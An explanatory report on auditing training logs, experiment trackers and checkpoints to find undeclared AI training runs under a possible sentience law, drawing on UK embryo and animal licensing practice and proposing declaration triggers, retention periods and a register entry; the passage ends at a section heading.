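# Auditing training logs, experiment trackers and checkpoint provenance for undeclared training runs

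## What a training run leaves behind and what makes it undeclared

An audit of training records examines the files, logs and saved models that accumulate while a developer builds an AI system. An inspector uses them to try to establish which models the developer trained, on what data and by what method. Developers keep most of this material so that engineers can repeat an experiment or restart one that crashed. Once a law restricts what developers may train, these records also become evidence of whether they complied.

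The restriction at issue would ban the creation of AI systems that might feel or suffer, or allow it only under licence. Scientists have no agreed test for whether a finished model feels anything, so inspectors would depend heavily on its development history. The unit of that history is the training run, which is one continuous process of adjusting a model on data or rewards, whether the developer starts from scratch or alters an existing model. A run is undeclared if the rules required the developer to declare it and the developer left it out of the declaration or described it falsely.

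### The state of the law

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have banned or licensed the creation of sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel pleasure or suffering. The evidence is mostly that no such law has been found. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 31 jurisdictions on their preparedness for artificial sentience and noted that the European Union's AI Act has no provisions on the moral status of AI. The OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics do not address it either. Rost's survey describes conditions in December 2025, covers only the national level and the EU, and relied on language models for much of the scoring, so it could have missed a local or very recent law.

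Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have barred AI systems from legal personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and legislators have introduced similar bills in 12 US states since 2022. None of the four laws restricts what a developer may train. Some of the newer bills go further and would rule out AI sentience by law. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites an Ohio bill under which no AI system could count as conscious or self-aware, and a Missouri bill that labels all AI systems "non-sentient entities". A state that enacted such wording could hardly license sentient AI, because no system could legally qualify as sentient. It could still regulate training by technical features, for instance by restricting runs that aim to produce affect-like capacities, meaning functional states that resemble pleasure,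 distress or drive, whether or not the system feels anything.

Two proposals come closer, though neither is law. According to Rost, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium until 2050 on work that risks creating artificial experience. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, recommend that AI systems be registered and that developers adopt network designs with minimal capacity to host consciousness. The bans that legislators have proposed concern a different property. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported bills in the United States and Britain. The American bill defines its target by capability, so it would not cover a far less capable system that might suffer. As Sanders and Casar summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it covers systems that match or exceed human cognition across a broad range of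 tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

### How training works

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A modest language model has several billion of them. Training begins when the computer passes a small portion of the data, called a batch, through the network. It then computes the loss, a single number measuring how far the output was from the desired one. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one quarter gives 1.39.

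Next the computer works out the gradient *g*, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. In its simplest form the gradient step is

new weight = old weight − *η* × *g*

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the move. A large run repeats this hundreds of thousands of times. Most runs use a refined version such as Adam, a method that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to scale the step. These averages are the optimizer state. Someone who has the weights alone can use the model or start a new run from it, but cannot resume the old run exactly where it stopped.

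The random seed is the starting number for the random number generator that sets the initial weights and shuffles the data. Repeating a run with the same code, data, settings and seed should produce nearly the same weights, with small differences because chips add numbers in varying order and round the results. The ordered data, settings, seeds and saved weights together form the training transcript, which another party could use to repeat the run.

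Developers usually train in stages. Pretraining starts with a network of random weights and trains it on an enormous body of text or images. Fine-tuning continues from an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or program scores them, and the gradient steps make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because this data is generated during the run, a transcript that lacks the attempts and their scores omits most of what shaped the model.

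The stages of training differ greatly in how much computation they need. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Pretraining a model of 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. Data-centre chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 58,000 chip-hours, or nine to ten days with 256 chips. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens would take about three chip-hours.

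### One run through a laboratory

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune that model to predict its own mistakes, a modest form of self-modelling, which is a system's ability to represent or predict its own internal states. The researcher edits the training program and saves the change as a commit, a dated and numbered version in the laboratory's code repository. A configuration file sets the learning rate, batch size and seed, and gives the locations of the data and the starting model. The researcher then submits the job to the scheduler, the program that divides a cluster's chips among its users. The scheduler logs the account, the number of chips and the start and end times.

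During the run, a data loader feeds batches to the chips and may log which files it read and in what order. An experiment tracker, software that records each run's settings, code version, metrics and output files, plots the loss as it falls. About every hundred steps, the program writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, often with the optimizer state. With Adam and the usual number formats, a full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight, so each one here is close to 100 gigabytes. If the researcher trains only a small add-on to the frozen model, which is common, the file may be only tens of megabytes. Afterwards, an evaluation program tests the result and stores the scores. On a server with eight chips, the whole job takes twenty-odd minutes and uses less than 4 kilowatt-hours.

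| Trace | Who controls it | How easily it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Code commit | Research team; the repository's host | An author can rewrite the history, but copies often survive on colleagues' machines and in backups |
| Configuration file | The researcher | One command deletes it; the tracker may hold a copy |
| Tracker entry | Project members; the vendor, if it hosts the service | Users can often delete it, or switch logging off before the run |
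| Scheduler job | Cluster administrators | Ordinary users cannot normally erase it; old entries may expire, and the job's name is whatever the user typed |
| Data-loader log | The researcher | Many programs never write one |
| Checkpoints | The researcher; storage administrators | Laboratories delete them routinely to free space |
| Evaluation results | Research and testing teams | Hard to remove completely, because people copy scores into slides and messages |
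| Storage logs and bills | Storage administrators or a cloud provider | Out of the researcher's reach; detailed logs expire sooner than bills |
| Power readings | Data-centre operator; the electricity supplier for the site total | Out of the researcher's reach, but too coarse to identify a short job |

The traces with the most detail about a run's purpose are thus the easiest to lose, and the durable ones show little more than that some chips were busy for some time. Control over the traces also depends on who owns the data centre. A developer that rents its chips leaves scheduler or billing records with a company that has its own reasons to keep them, whereas a developer that runs its own data centre employs nearly everyone in the middle column. Record-keeping duties can change how long a trace lasts, but not who controls it.

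### Correctness and completeness

An auditor has to determine whether the developer accurately described the runs it declared (correctness) and whether it declared every run it was required to (completeness).

A declaration is incorrect if it misdescribes a run. For example, a developer might declare a fine-tuning run on 100 million tokens of customer-service transcripts and give the right model and date, when a fifth of the data was dialogues that taught the model to report distress. A declaration can also be incomplete even though it describes every listed run accurately. Another developer might leave out the twenty-minute job above, which a researcher submitted one evening under the name "debug", and checking the listed runs would not reveal the omission.

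*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem along the same line, between verifying that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and verifying that no undeclared uses exist. It splits the second task into accounting for the use of known data centres and making sure that there are no hidden ones.

Completeness is harder to check because it is a claim about everything the developer did. An inspector can check a declared run by demanding the data, comparing file fingerprints or repeating a few steps, but has nothing to ask for when a run is missing. The usual solution is to find an independent total and subtract the declared runs from it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes showing that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which other runs did. If a cluster could have supplied *C* chip-hours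 in a month and the declared runs account for *D*, any hidden runs on that cluster can have used at most *C* − *D* chip-hours.

The subtraction is much better at detecting large runs than small ones. A cluster of 256 chips supplies about 184,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. An uncertainty of 1 percent in the accounts leaves 1,840 chip-hours unexplained, enough for some 600 fine-tuning runs like the one above. The method also fails if the developer has chips that the inspector does not know about. A developer can also hide a run by overstating the chip-hours of a declared one, so the inspector has to verify how many each declared run used before relying on the remainder.

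### The developer an inspector should expect

How closely an auditor needs to look depends on how the developer is likely to behave. Shavit models the developer as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Such a developer answers letters, allows inspections and hands over tidy records. It will not leave a tracker entry whose name reveals the violation. If a log is missing, it will offer an ordinary explanation, such as a full disk or a retention setting.

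This assumption makes an audit feasible because a covert adversary responds to risk. Suppose a hidden run is worth *G* to the developer, discovery would bring a penalty of *L*, and the chance of discovery is *p*. On a simple calculation, the run is worthwhile only while (1 − *p*) × *G* exceeds *p* × *L*. If the penalty is nine times the gain, any chance of discovery above one in ten deters the developer. An inspector can therefore work from samples. The calculation fails if the developer can escape the penalty by destroying evidence or refusing access, which is why Baker and colleagues suggest that a regime could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

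The model fits some cases poorly. If a researcher hides a project from an honest company, the administrators' logs are good evidence. Disorder is probably also a common cause of undeclared runs, because laboratories start many short jobs that nobody labels. An inspector who treats every gap as concealment will accuse many people who were only careless.

Most of the methods available to such an inspector come from work on other problems. Shavit writes about rules on large-scale computing, as do Baker and colleagues, who consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months. Proof-of-learning, the protocol on which Shavit builds, was meant in part to settle disputes over who had trained a model. Even within this field, most recent effort has gone to problems other than training. *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers,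 where proving which version of a model is running received considerable attention and evidence about training processes was a direction for future research. Many of the methods they discussed were not yet ready for use at scale.

Methods designed to enforce limits on computing power fit a rule on sentience awkwardly. A run that breaks a compute limit is large by definition and hard to hide. Nobody knows how much training an affect-like capacity requires, and a short fine-tuning run might be enough, but Shavit states that his framework does not apply to small-scale training. He also observes that beneficial and harmful training need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Chip counts and power readings can therefore help an inspector discover that a run took place, but evidence of its purpose has to come from configuration files, data and reward records, which are the easiest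 for a developer to delete.

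## How embryo and animal inspectors use licences, registers and consent records

British law already restricts some research to protect its subjects. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects living animals in laboratories, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 protects human embryos outside the body. Under both Acts a scientist must describe the work and obtain a licence before starting. Inspectors later compare the licence with records that the laboratory mostly keeps itself. An inspector of training runs is in much the same position.

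### Permission to use embryos

A UK laboratory that wants to study human embryos applies for a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics and embryo research. Each research licence covers one project at named premises for up to three years. Outside scientists review the application, and HFEA inspectors visit the laboratory. A committee then decides whether the project needs human embryos, whether the proposed number is reasonable, and whether its aim, such as improving infertility treatment, is one the law allows. New projects can get shorter licences. In HFEA's *Latest decisions on clinics* (2026), the two first-time research licences approved in May 2026 were for one year, while the renewals were for three.

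Every licence names one individual, the "person responsible", who supervises the work and whom inspectors can ask about gaps in the records. That person has a legal duty to ensure that staff, equipment and practices are suitable and that everyone complies with the licence. The HFEA must approve the appointment. Under the guidance in HFEA's *Annex iii* (2023), an update to its code of practice, centres should choose a different person as licence holder, and the person responsible should answer requests for documents promptly and cooperate fully with inspections.

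Researchers may not keep or use an embryo after 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that is sooner. The primitive streak is a line of cells that marks where the body's axis will form. The HFEA has recommended changing the law to allow 28 days, and its *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 May 2026* (2026) record that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics expected to publish a report on the rule that autumn. An inspector can check any limit in days by comparing two dates in a laboratory log.

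Scientists can now grow stem cells into structures that imitate embryos, but the Act does not cover these models, as the HFEA notes in its annual report for 2024–25. A laboratory that works only on embryo models needs no embryo licence, however closely the models come to resemble embryos.

### Consent forms and the embryo log

Research embryos often come from couples who have finished fertility treatment, and the paperwork starts at the clinic. The *Assisted Conception Unit inspection report* (2012) from the Human Tissue Authority (HTA), a neighbouring regulator, describes how one unit obtained consent. A research nurse sent interested patients a leaflet about the project and the possible uses of stem cells grown from their embryos. The nurse explained that they did not have to take part and could withdraw until researchers began to culture the embryos. Before arranging collection, the nurse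 confirmed that the patients had given signed consent.

Storing an embryo also requires continuous written consent from the gamete providers, the people whose egg and sperm produced it. Storage can therefore become unlawful when the consent on file expires, even if nothing has happened to the embryo. The regulator, the HFEA, reported a court case in which 15 sets of applicants asked for permission to continue storage after their consent had expired, and said it had not opposed any of them.

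Under the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act* (1990), a centre must keep proper records and let HFEA staff enter and inspect its premises as conditions of its licence. The centre must also be able to trace embryos intended for treatment. The Act's list of *Principal terms used* defines this as being able to locate an embryo at any step from procurement to use or disposal, and to identify its donor and everyone who carried out any activity on it.

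The HFEA also collects totals from research centres. According to *Clinic Focus*, its newsletter for clinics, every centre had until 31 January 2026 to report how many embryos it created, used or disposed of in 2025, and the person responsible had to confirm that the figures were true. HFEA's *General Directions 0012* (2022) require a research project to keep its totals, results and conclusions for at least three years after the final report. Clinics must keep consent forms and laboratory data on treatment for at least 30 years, so the donor's records should last much longer than the researcher's.

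These records allow a simple balance:

embryos in storage at year's end = embryos in storage at the start + embryos received − embryos used − embryos disposed of or sent elsewhere

Transfers provide a further check because they involve two centres. Under the HFEA's *General Direction 0005* (2017), since replaced by a newer version, one form recorded how many embryos arrived from another centre, and a second recorded how many left storage and why. If a clinic reports sending 40 embryos and a laboratory reports receiving 37, the HFEA can ask both about the other three.

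An auditor checks the log against the storage tank in both directions, and a sample is often enough. The auditor picks entries from the log and looks for those labels in the tank, which reveals missing embryos, then picks labels in the tank and looks for their log entries and consent forms, which reveals unrecorded ones.

### An inspection at the Francis Crick Institute

On 20 October 2015 two HFEA inspectors visited the Francis Crick Institute's laboratory at Mill Hill in London. Kathy Niakan, the person responsible, had applied to renew a licence for research on early human development and stem cells. Niakan also wanted to add experiments that would edit genes in embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. The HFEA's *Licence Committee minutes* (2016) include the inspectors' report.

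Two fertility clinics donated the embryos. The laboratory gave each embryo it used a unique label and recorded how staff cultured and handled it. Staff regularly reviewed these notes to make sure that no culture passed 14 days. The inspectors checked the list of stored embryos and found none kept beyond the legal storage period or the donors' consent. They also found that the storage and usage records were kept in a form that prevented anyone from removing data, a standard few experiment trackers would meet.

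In 2014 the project received 316 embryos and used 149, and 421 remained in storage. If no other embryos left storage, the laboratory must have started the year with 421 − 316 + 149 = 254. The published report omits the opening figure, but an inspector could look it up in the previous year's return.

Over the three-year licence, the laboratory received 736 embryos, thawed 367 and found 118 good enough for research, yet it reported using 149 in 2014 alone. The annual figure most likely included embryos that staff thawed and then had to discard. The inspectors did not comment on the difference. Comparing such figures is informative only if everyone agrees on what counts as "used".

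The high number of failed thaws also deserved attention because a researcher could divert an embryo to a forbidden experiment and record it as "did not survive thawing". One of the scientists reviewing the application had asked about the survival rate. HFEA staff discussed it with a donating clinic during that clinic's inspection and were satisfied with the outcome.

The inspectors based their findings on storage on the laboratory's records and did not mention counting the frozen embryos. They also looked at the rooms and noticed that an incubator in a space shared with other groups had no lock. Niakan promised not to use it until it had one. The only major breach in the report concerned ethics approval. An ethics committee had approved the existing research but not the gene editing, partly because it had at first told the laboratory to get the HFEA licence before applying. The HFEA renewed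 the licence for three years on condition that none of the new work began before it had ethics approval.

### Three licences for an animal experiment

The Animals in Science Regulation Unit, part of the Home Office (Britain's interior ministry), administers the 1986 Act in England, Scotland and Wales. An experiment normally needs three licences. For example, a university researcher who wants to inject mice with a new drug needs a personal licence to give injections to mice. A project licence must authorise the programme of work, and it sets out the permitted procedures and limits, such as how many the team may carry out and how severely the animals may suffer. An establishment licence must cover the room where the injections take place. Breeders and suppliers of listed species also need establishment licences.

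An auditor can take one line from a laboratory notebook and check the name, the procedure and the room against separate documents. Many breaches are mismatches between the work and these documents. According to the Home Office's *Animals in Science Regulation Unit annual report 2024* (2025), 68 of the 146 breaches confirmed in 2024 involved work outside the terms of a project licence. In another 11, someone lacked the right personal licence, and in two the work or the animals were in an unauthorised room. At the end of 2024, the unit oversaw 134 establishments, 2,315 active project licences and 13,311 personal licences.

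Before granting a project licence, an inspector weighs the likely harm to the animals against the likely benefit of the research. The applicant must also show that there is no scientifically satisfactory alternative to using animals, and that the project uses as few as its aims require. Laboratories report their procedures annually, and the Home Office uses these returns to publish national statistics by species, purpose and severity.

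Under Standard Condition 18, which applies to every project licence, the licence holder must notify the regulator as soon as possible if the work has exceeded, or is likely to have exceeded, a severity limit or another control in the licence. Sending a notice does not amount to admitting a breach, because an animal may react worse than anyone could have predicted. The regulator received 2,466 notices in 2024. An inspector can respond by giving advice, reviewing whether the licence needs changing or starting an investigation.

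A typical audit lasts one day and involves one to three inspectors. They look at housing and care, and check whether procedures match the licences and whether the people named on the establishment licence understand their duties. They also check whether anyone has used animals in areas that the licence does not list, which is the closest equivalent to looking for an undeclared training run. The regulator chooses sites partly by risk, taking account of past breaches and the number and species of animals.

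### How breaches come to light

The campaign group Cruelty Free International wrote on PoliticsHome that the regulator's 68 audits in 2024 found only 3 percent of the cases of non-compliance, while establishments reported 69 percent themselves. The Home Office report confirms all three figures. Of the 146 cases, 101 came from self-reports, 36 from Standard Condition 18 notices, four from audits, three from licensing staff, and the other two from the regulator's advice team and the annual return of procedures.

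Licence holders also write the Standard Condition 18 notices. Counting both routes, the unit depended on them for 137 cases, or 94 percent, rather than 69 percent. The audits reached about half of all establishments, and only ten were unannounced. The unit's compliance team had four inspectors at the end of the year.

Cruelty Free International concludes that many incidents probably go unreported because inspections and enforcement are inadequate. Animal Aid adds in *Non-compliances reported in the Animals in Science Regulation Unit (ASRU) annual report* that nobody has ever been prosecuted for harming an animal in a laboratory. Critics also dispute how much harm the known breaches did. The Home Office counted 189 animals whose welfare suffered significantly because of breaches in 2024, whereas Animal Free Research UK calculated in *Take Action* that at least 542 died or had to be killed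 after such incidents.

The Home Office regards self-reporting as a sign that an establishment is trying to comply and that its staff know their duties. It describes auditing as "not primarily an enforcement activity" and as a way to monitor and educate. When an MP asked how the department would get better at detecting welfare failings, a minister referred to the range of detection methods in the annual report and to regulatory reforms then under way (UK Parliament, 2025).

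The 2024 figures show how the regulator learned of the breaches it knows about, but not how many it missed. A low yield from audits could mean that establishments had already reported most of their mistakes, or that a one-day visit by appointment rarely uncovers any. To find out which, auditors could visit a random sample of establishments unannounced and count how many of the breaches they found were already on file. If 15 out of 20 were, that would suggest that establishments report about three quarters of the breaches an auditor can see. The annual report contains no such comparison. Even a high reporting rate would be little evidence about deliberate concealment, since a person who hides an experiment from colleagues will hide it from auditors too.

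Most of the breaches on record look like accidents or confusion. Imperial College London's *FOI response IMPFOI-24-158, Instances of non-compliance* lists cases the university itself reported. In one from 2019, staff left two animals in a recovery box overnight without food or water. In another, a person without the required authority took blood samples. The largest case nationally in 2024 was a fault in a building's environmental controls. It affected more than 15,000 mice and rats, but only five suffered harm that met the regulator's threshold.

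Penalties for such mistakes are light. In three quarters of the 2024 cases, the only consequence was advice from an inspector, which the regulator reserves for minor breaches with no intention to evade the law. Evidence of dishonesty counts against a licence holder, and serious cases can end in the loss of a licence or a referral for prosecution. Leniency towards honest mistakes probably makes people readier to admit them. A covert adversary breaks a rule only if it can still appear compliant, so it would not report itself. High rates of self-reporting by animal laboratories are therefore weak evidence about how a determined AI developer would behave.

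The HFEA says its inspectors found an average of 1.5 failures to comply per inspection of fertility clinics in 2024/25, and clinics reported 792 incidents. Its inspectors may record smaller problems than the Home Office counts, because the Home Office's total includes only breaches it has investigated and confirmed.

HFEA inspections can also miss serious trouble. The regulator visited the Homerton Fertility Centre in London in February 2023 and recommended renewing its licence for three years without extra conditions. Progress Educational Trust's *Homerton Fertility Centre to start phased reopening after investigation* reported that the clinic then had several incidents, including one in which staff could not find embryos in the solution they had been frozen in. The HFEA later suspended the licence with immediate effect. According to Progress Educational Trust, the Telegraph claimed that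 the regulator stepped in after the newspaper passed on whistleblowers' concerns.

### What carries over to training runs

A law on AI that might suffer could borrow much of this machinery. The parts that depend on counting physical things transfer badly.

| Feature | Embryo and animal research | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Prior permission | A licence states the aim, methods and limits before work starts | Carries over; laboratories change plans often, so a licence would have to cover a series of related runs |
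| Named responsible person | One individual answers for the project or site | Carries over |
| Licences for person, project and place | An auditor can check each experiment against all three | Carries over in part; one researcher can start runs in several data centres from a laptop |
| Duty to report an exceeded limit | Standard Condition 18 notices | Carries over if the licence sets limits that staff can measure |
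| Counts that must balance | Embryos and animals are separate objects, and their numbers should add up | Carries over for computing time, which a run uses up, but not for checkpoints |
| Matching records held by someone else | Donating clinics and licensed breeders | Carries over where the developer rents chips; much weaker where it owns them |
| Proof of disposal | A destroyed embryo cannot return to the freezer | Does not carry over; deleting one copy reveals nothing about the others |
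| A fixed biological limit | Fourteen days or the primitive streak | No agreed equivalent |
| Consent | Written consent from the gamete providers; animals cannot give it | No record of consent by the model exists |

Copying is the biggest problem in applying the embryo method to checkpoints. Someone who removes an embryo from a tank must either leave a gap in the count or write a false entry, but an engineer can copy a checkpoint to another drive and leave the original where it was. An inspector who finds every declared checkpoint in place therefore learns nothing about extra copies or runs that started from them. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, can identify a checkpoint much as a label identifies an embryo, because identical copies share the same hash. However, it doesn't show how many copies exist, and it changes after a single further training step.

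Computing time is more like an embryo, because a chip-hour used for one run is not available for another. But each chip-hour is a tiny share of the total. An inspector can follow up one missing embryo among 421 by its label, but a small fine-tuning run would go unnoticed in the accounts of a large cluster. A register of training runs would therefore have to describe each run in enough detail for an inspector to compare it with other evidence.

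Consent is the other large difference, although the contrast with embryo regulation is smaller than it first appears, because the embryo does not consent either. The consent forms record the wishes of the people who provided the egg and sperm. A developer could keep similar records for the people whose writing or conversations went into a training set, but these would protect the contributors, not the model. A model could say it agrees to be trained, but its developer may have trained it to say so.

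The animal regime is a closer precedent because it was designed for subjects that may suffer and cannot consent. An inspector judges the harm on the animal's behalf before the experiment, and the licence holder watches for signs that the harm has exceeded the limit. An AI regulator could divide the work the same way, but it would first have to decide what counts as a sign of suffering in a model, since models have no equivalent of an animal that stops eating or cannot stand.

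## Deciding which runs must be declared and which records kept

Training runs lack the clear boundaries that separate one embryo or mouse from another, so whoever writes the rule must first define where one run ends and the next begins. The rule can then set out which runs a developer must declare, when, and with what records.

### What counts as one run

Restarts are the most common difficulty. Large runs crash often, and engineers resume them from the latest checkpoint. If the data, objective and settings stay the same, it is still the same run, but the scheduler shows a new job, so the register should list both job numbers. When the loss suddenly jumps, engineers also go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches that seem to have caused it. That is still one run, but the accounts must include the chip-hours spent on the abandoned stretch. If someone resumes an old checkpoint with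 different data or a different reward, that is a new run.

In a sweep, a researcher launches the same program with perhaps 200 combinations of learning rate and batch size to see which works best. These are 200 runs, since each adjusts its own set of weights. One entry can cover them all if it includes an automatically generated list of every run's settings. But one of the 200 could use a different reward without the shared description mentioning it, so any run that departs from that description needs its own entry.

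The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as starting with its large pretraining run and count everything the same company does to it afterwards, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model. That suits a law about products, but under a sentience rule it would let a developer turn one base model into both a customer-service assistant and a system trained to report distress, and declare only one model. A sentience rule should treat each fine-tune as a separate run and require the developer to name the parent model.

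Merging means combining the weights of two or more checkpoints, for example by averaging them. It produces a new model without any gradient steps, so it isn't training, and the rule has to mention it by name. When the Commission assesses a merged model, it adds up the computation used to produce the weights that went into it. Merging two separately trained models of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each would give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵, which crosses a legal threshold that neither model reached alone.

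### Three possible triggers

Most frontier AI laws select models by the computing power used to train them. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can competently do a wide range of tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is about 7 million chip-hours, or a month on 10,000 chips. Developers can estimate the figure in advance, and inspectors can compare it with chip counts. The Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's capabilities. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also use pretraining compute as a proxy, because they consider AI safety too poorly understood to support a better rule. They add that agreements may later have to cover post-training, the stages that follow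 pretraining.

A rule about sentience has no obvious reason to depend on the amount of training compute, because a short fine-tuning run might be enough to create an affect-like capacity. A twenty-minute fine-tune of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a two-millionth of the EU threshold. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the original provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The fine-tune would use one twenty-thousandth of the original compute. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning with far less than a third of the compute quickly and materially changed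 a model's capabilities.

The EU rules also leave out narrow systems of any size. The Commission's guidelines exclude a model trained only to play video games from the definition, even at 10²⁴ operations. The rules would therefore not cover an agent that learns from rewards and penalties in a simulated world, though it may be more likely than a translation program to have affect-like states.

A trigger based on stated purpose, like those for embryo and animal licences, avoids the problem of size. The developer would declare any run meant to produce, strengthen, study or suppress an affect-like or self-modelling capacity. Suppression is included because training a model to stop reporting distress might remove the reports without removing the underlying state. This trigger misses capacities that emerge by accident from ordinary training on human writing, and developers can evade it by lying.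 However, a configuration file that contradicts the stated purpose is evidence of a false declaration, which is much easier to prove than that a model feels anything.

The third option is a list of design features that inspectors can look for in code. One would be a reward tied to an internal state. Suppose an agent in a simulation has an energy level *e* and a target level *e\**, and its designer sets

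reward = task score − *k* × |*e* − *e\**|

where *k* sets how much the energy level matters. The agent then scores worse the further its energy strays from the target, which gives it something like hunger. The list could also include training a model to predict its own errors or activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network.

A rule based on a list of features misses any that arise in training without being designed, and a developer who has read the list can design around it. The list can also cover too much. Many large models divide their work among subnetworks called experts, and developers add a penalty, calculated from the network's internal routing scores, to spread the work evenly. A rule on rewards calculated from internal states, read literally, would cover all these models. The regulator would have to write exceptions and revise the list often.

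Since each trigger misses different runs, a rule can join them with "or". A training run would be declarable if at least one of these conditions held:

- Its compute, plus whatever the developer has spent on the same lineage since the last declaration, exceeds a threshold. (Lineage is the chain of earlier models from which it came. Counting it stops developers from splitting one large run into small ones.)
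- Anyone who commissioned, designed or started the run meant it to produce, strengthen, study or suppress an affect-like or self-modelling capacity.
- Its code, reward or data contains a feature on the regulator's list.

Mergers would follow the same test. Runs that need not be declared would still need one line in a log, with the job number, account, parent model and chip-hours. Without that line, an inspector who subtracts the declared runs from a cluster's total chip-hours cannot tell what used the rest.

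### Deadlines, amendments and retention

Most existing duties begin when a company releases a model, but one EU duty can begin earlier. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, and under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before the large pretraining run starts. If a system might suffer during training, a declaration at release comes too late. But waiting two weeks to start a twenty-minute job would be impractical. A developer could instead hold permission for a programme of related runs, and its software could file each entry when the scheduler accepts the job. If a capacity appears by accident, the deadline would run from the test that revealed it, much as animal researchers must report when a procedure exceeds its severity limit.

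If a developer changes a run's purpose, reward, data sources or parent model, or adds a listed feature, it should amend the entry before the next gradient step. A crash, a change of chips or a lower learning rate needs no amendment, because the logs already record it. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent in compute estimates, which on a run of 10²⁵ operations is enough to hide some 700,000 fine-tunes of the size above. The register should therefore contain both the estimate and the scheduler's final figure.

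Amendments should add to an entry without erasing the old version. Companies can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025), signatories keep earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets the same period for descriptions of a model's architecture and evaluations, and at least five years for records of serious incidents. A period counted from market release never starts if a laboratory does not release the model. Counting from the last use of the model, or of any model derived from it, would cover unreleased models too.

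Text files cost almost nothing to keep, but checkpoints do. If a pretraining run of 500,000 steps saves 100 gigabytes every hundred steps, it leaves 5,000 checkpoints, or 500 terabytes. Keeping one in 50 reduces this to 10 terabytes. It also makes replay more expensive. In a replay, an inspector repeats the training between two checkpoints to see whether one leads to the other. For a run of 58,000 chip-hours, the shortest possible replay would grow from about 12 chip-hours to 580. A reasonable schedule for declarable runs might look like this:

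| Record | Keep for |
|---|---|
| Register entry with all its versions; code, configuration, reward program, tracker and scheduler logs | Ten years after the last use of the model or its descendants |
| First and last checkpoints | The same ten years |
| Intermediate checkpoints | All until the first audit closes, then one in 50 |
| Training data | The same ten years; if privacy or copyright law requires deletion, a hash and a dated note |
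| The model's attempts and scores in reinforcement learning | Two years in full, then a random sample |
| One-line log of all other runs | Five years |

### A model register entry

The Model Documentation Form in the EU code has many of the necessary fields, including data sources, compute, a hash and a description of what the model is designed to optimise for. However, the form covers a model on the market, and it records a parent model only if that model was also on the market. An entry for a run also needs the job number, the reward and the names of those responsible. In this invented example, a laboratory declares a fine-tune that teaches a model to predict its own mistakes.

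| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and version | Permanent number; each amendment adds a version | 2027-0318, version 2 |
| People | Person responsible; whoever submitted the job | R. Okafor; L. Brandt |
| Type of run | Pretraining, fine-tune, reinforcement learning, sweep or merger | Fine-tune |
| Parent model | Name and hash of the starting checkpoint | Heron-7B, hash a41f…9c02 |
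| Purpose | One plain sentence | Teach the model to predict whether its answer will be wrong |
| Trigger | Compute, purpose or listed feature | Purpose; listed feature (predicts its own errors) |
| Objective or reward | Formula and location of the code | Negative log probability of the correct label, "right" or "wrong"; file loss.py |
| Data | Sources, size, and hash of the file list | 100 million tokens of exam questions with the model's own answers; hash 77be…10d4 |
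| Compute | Estimate, then measured figure | 3.0 chip-hours; 2.9 measured (4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations) |
| Place and time | Data centre, job numbers, start and end | Leeds, job 884213, 9 March 2027, 18:02 to 18:24 |
| Code and settings | Commit, configuration hash, seed | Commit 5d20e7; hash c93a…e18b; seed 17 |
| Results | Hash of each checkpoint; evaluation scores | Two checkpoints; foresees 81 percent of its errors, up from 62 |
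| Amendments | What changed, when and why | Version 2, 17:40, before the start: medical questions replaced arithmetic |
| Storage | Where the records are and when they may go | Archive B; ten years after last use |

Software can fill in most of these fields from the scheduler and code repository. A person has to describe the purpose, reward and data, and a false statement would matter most in those fields.

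### What officials can already demand

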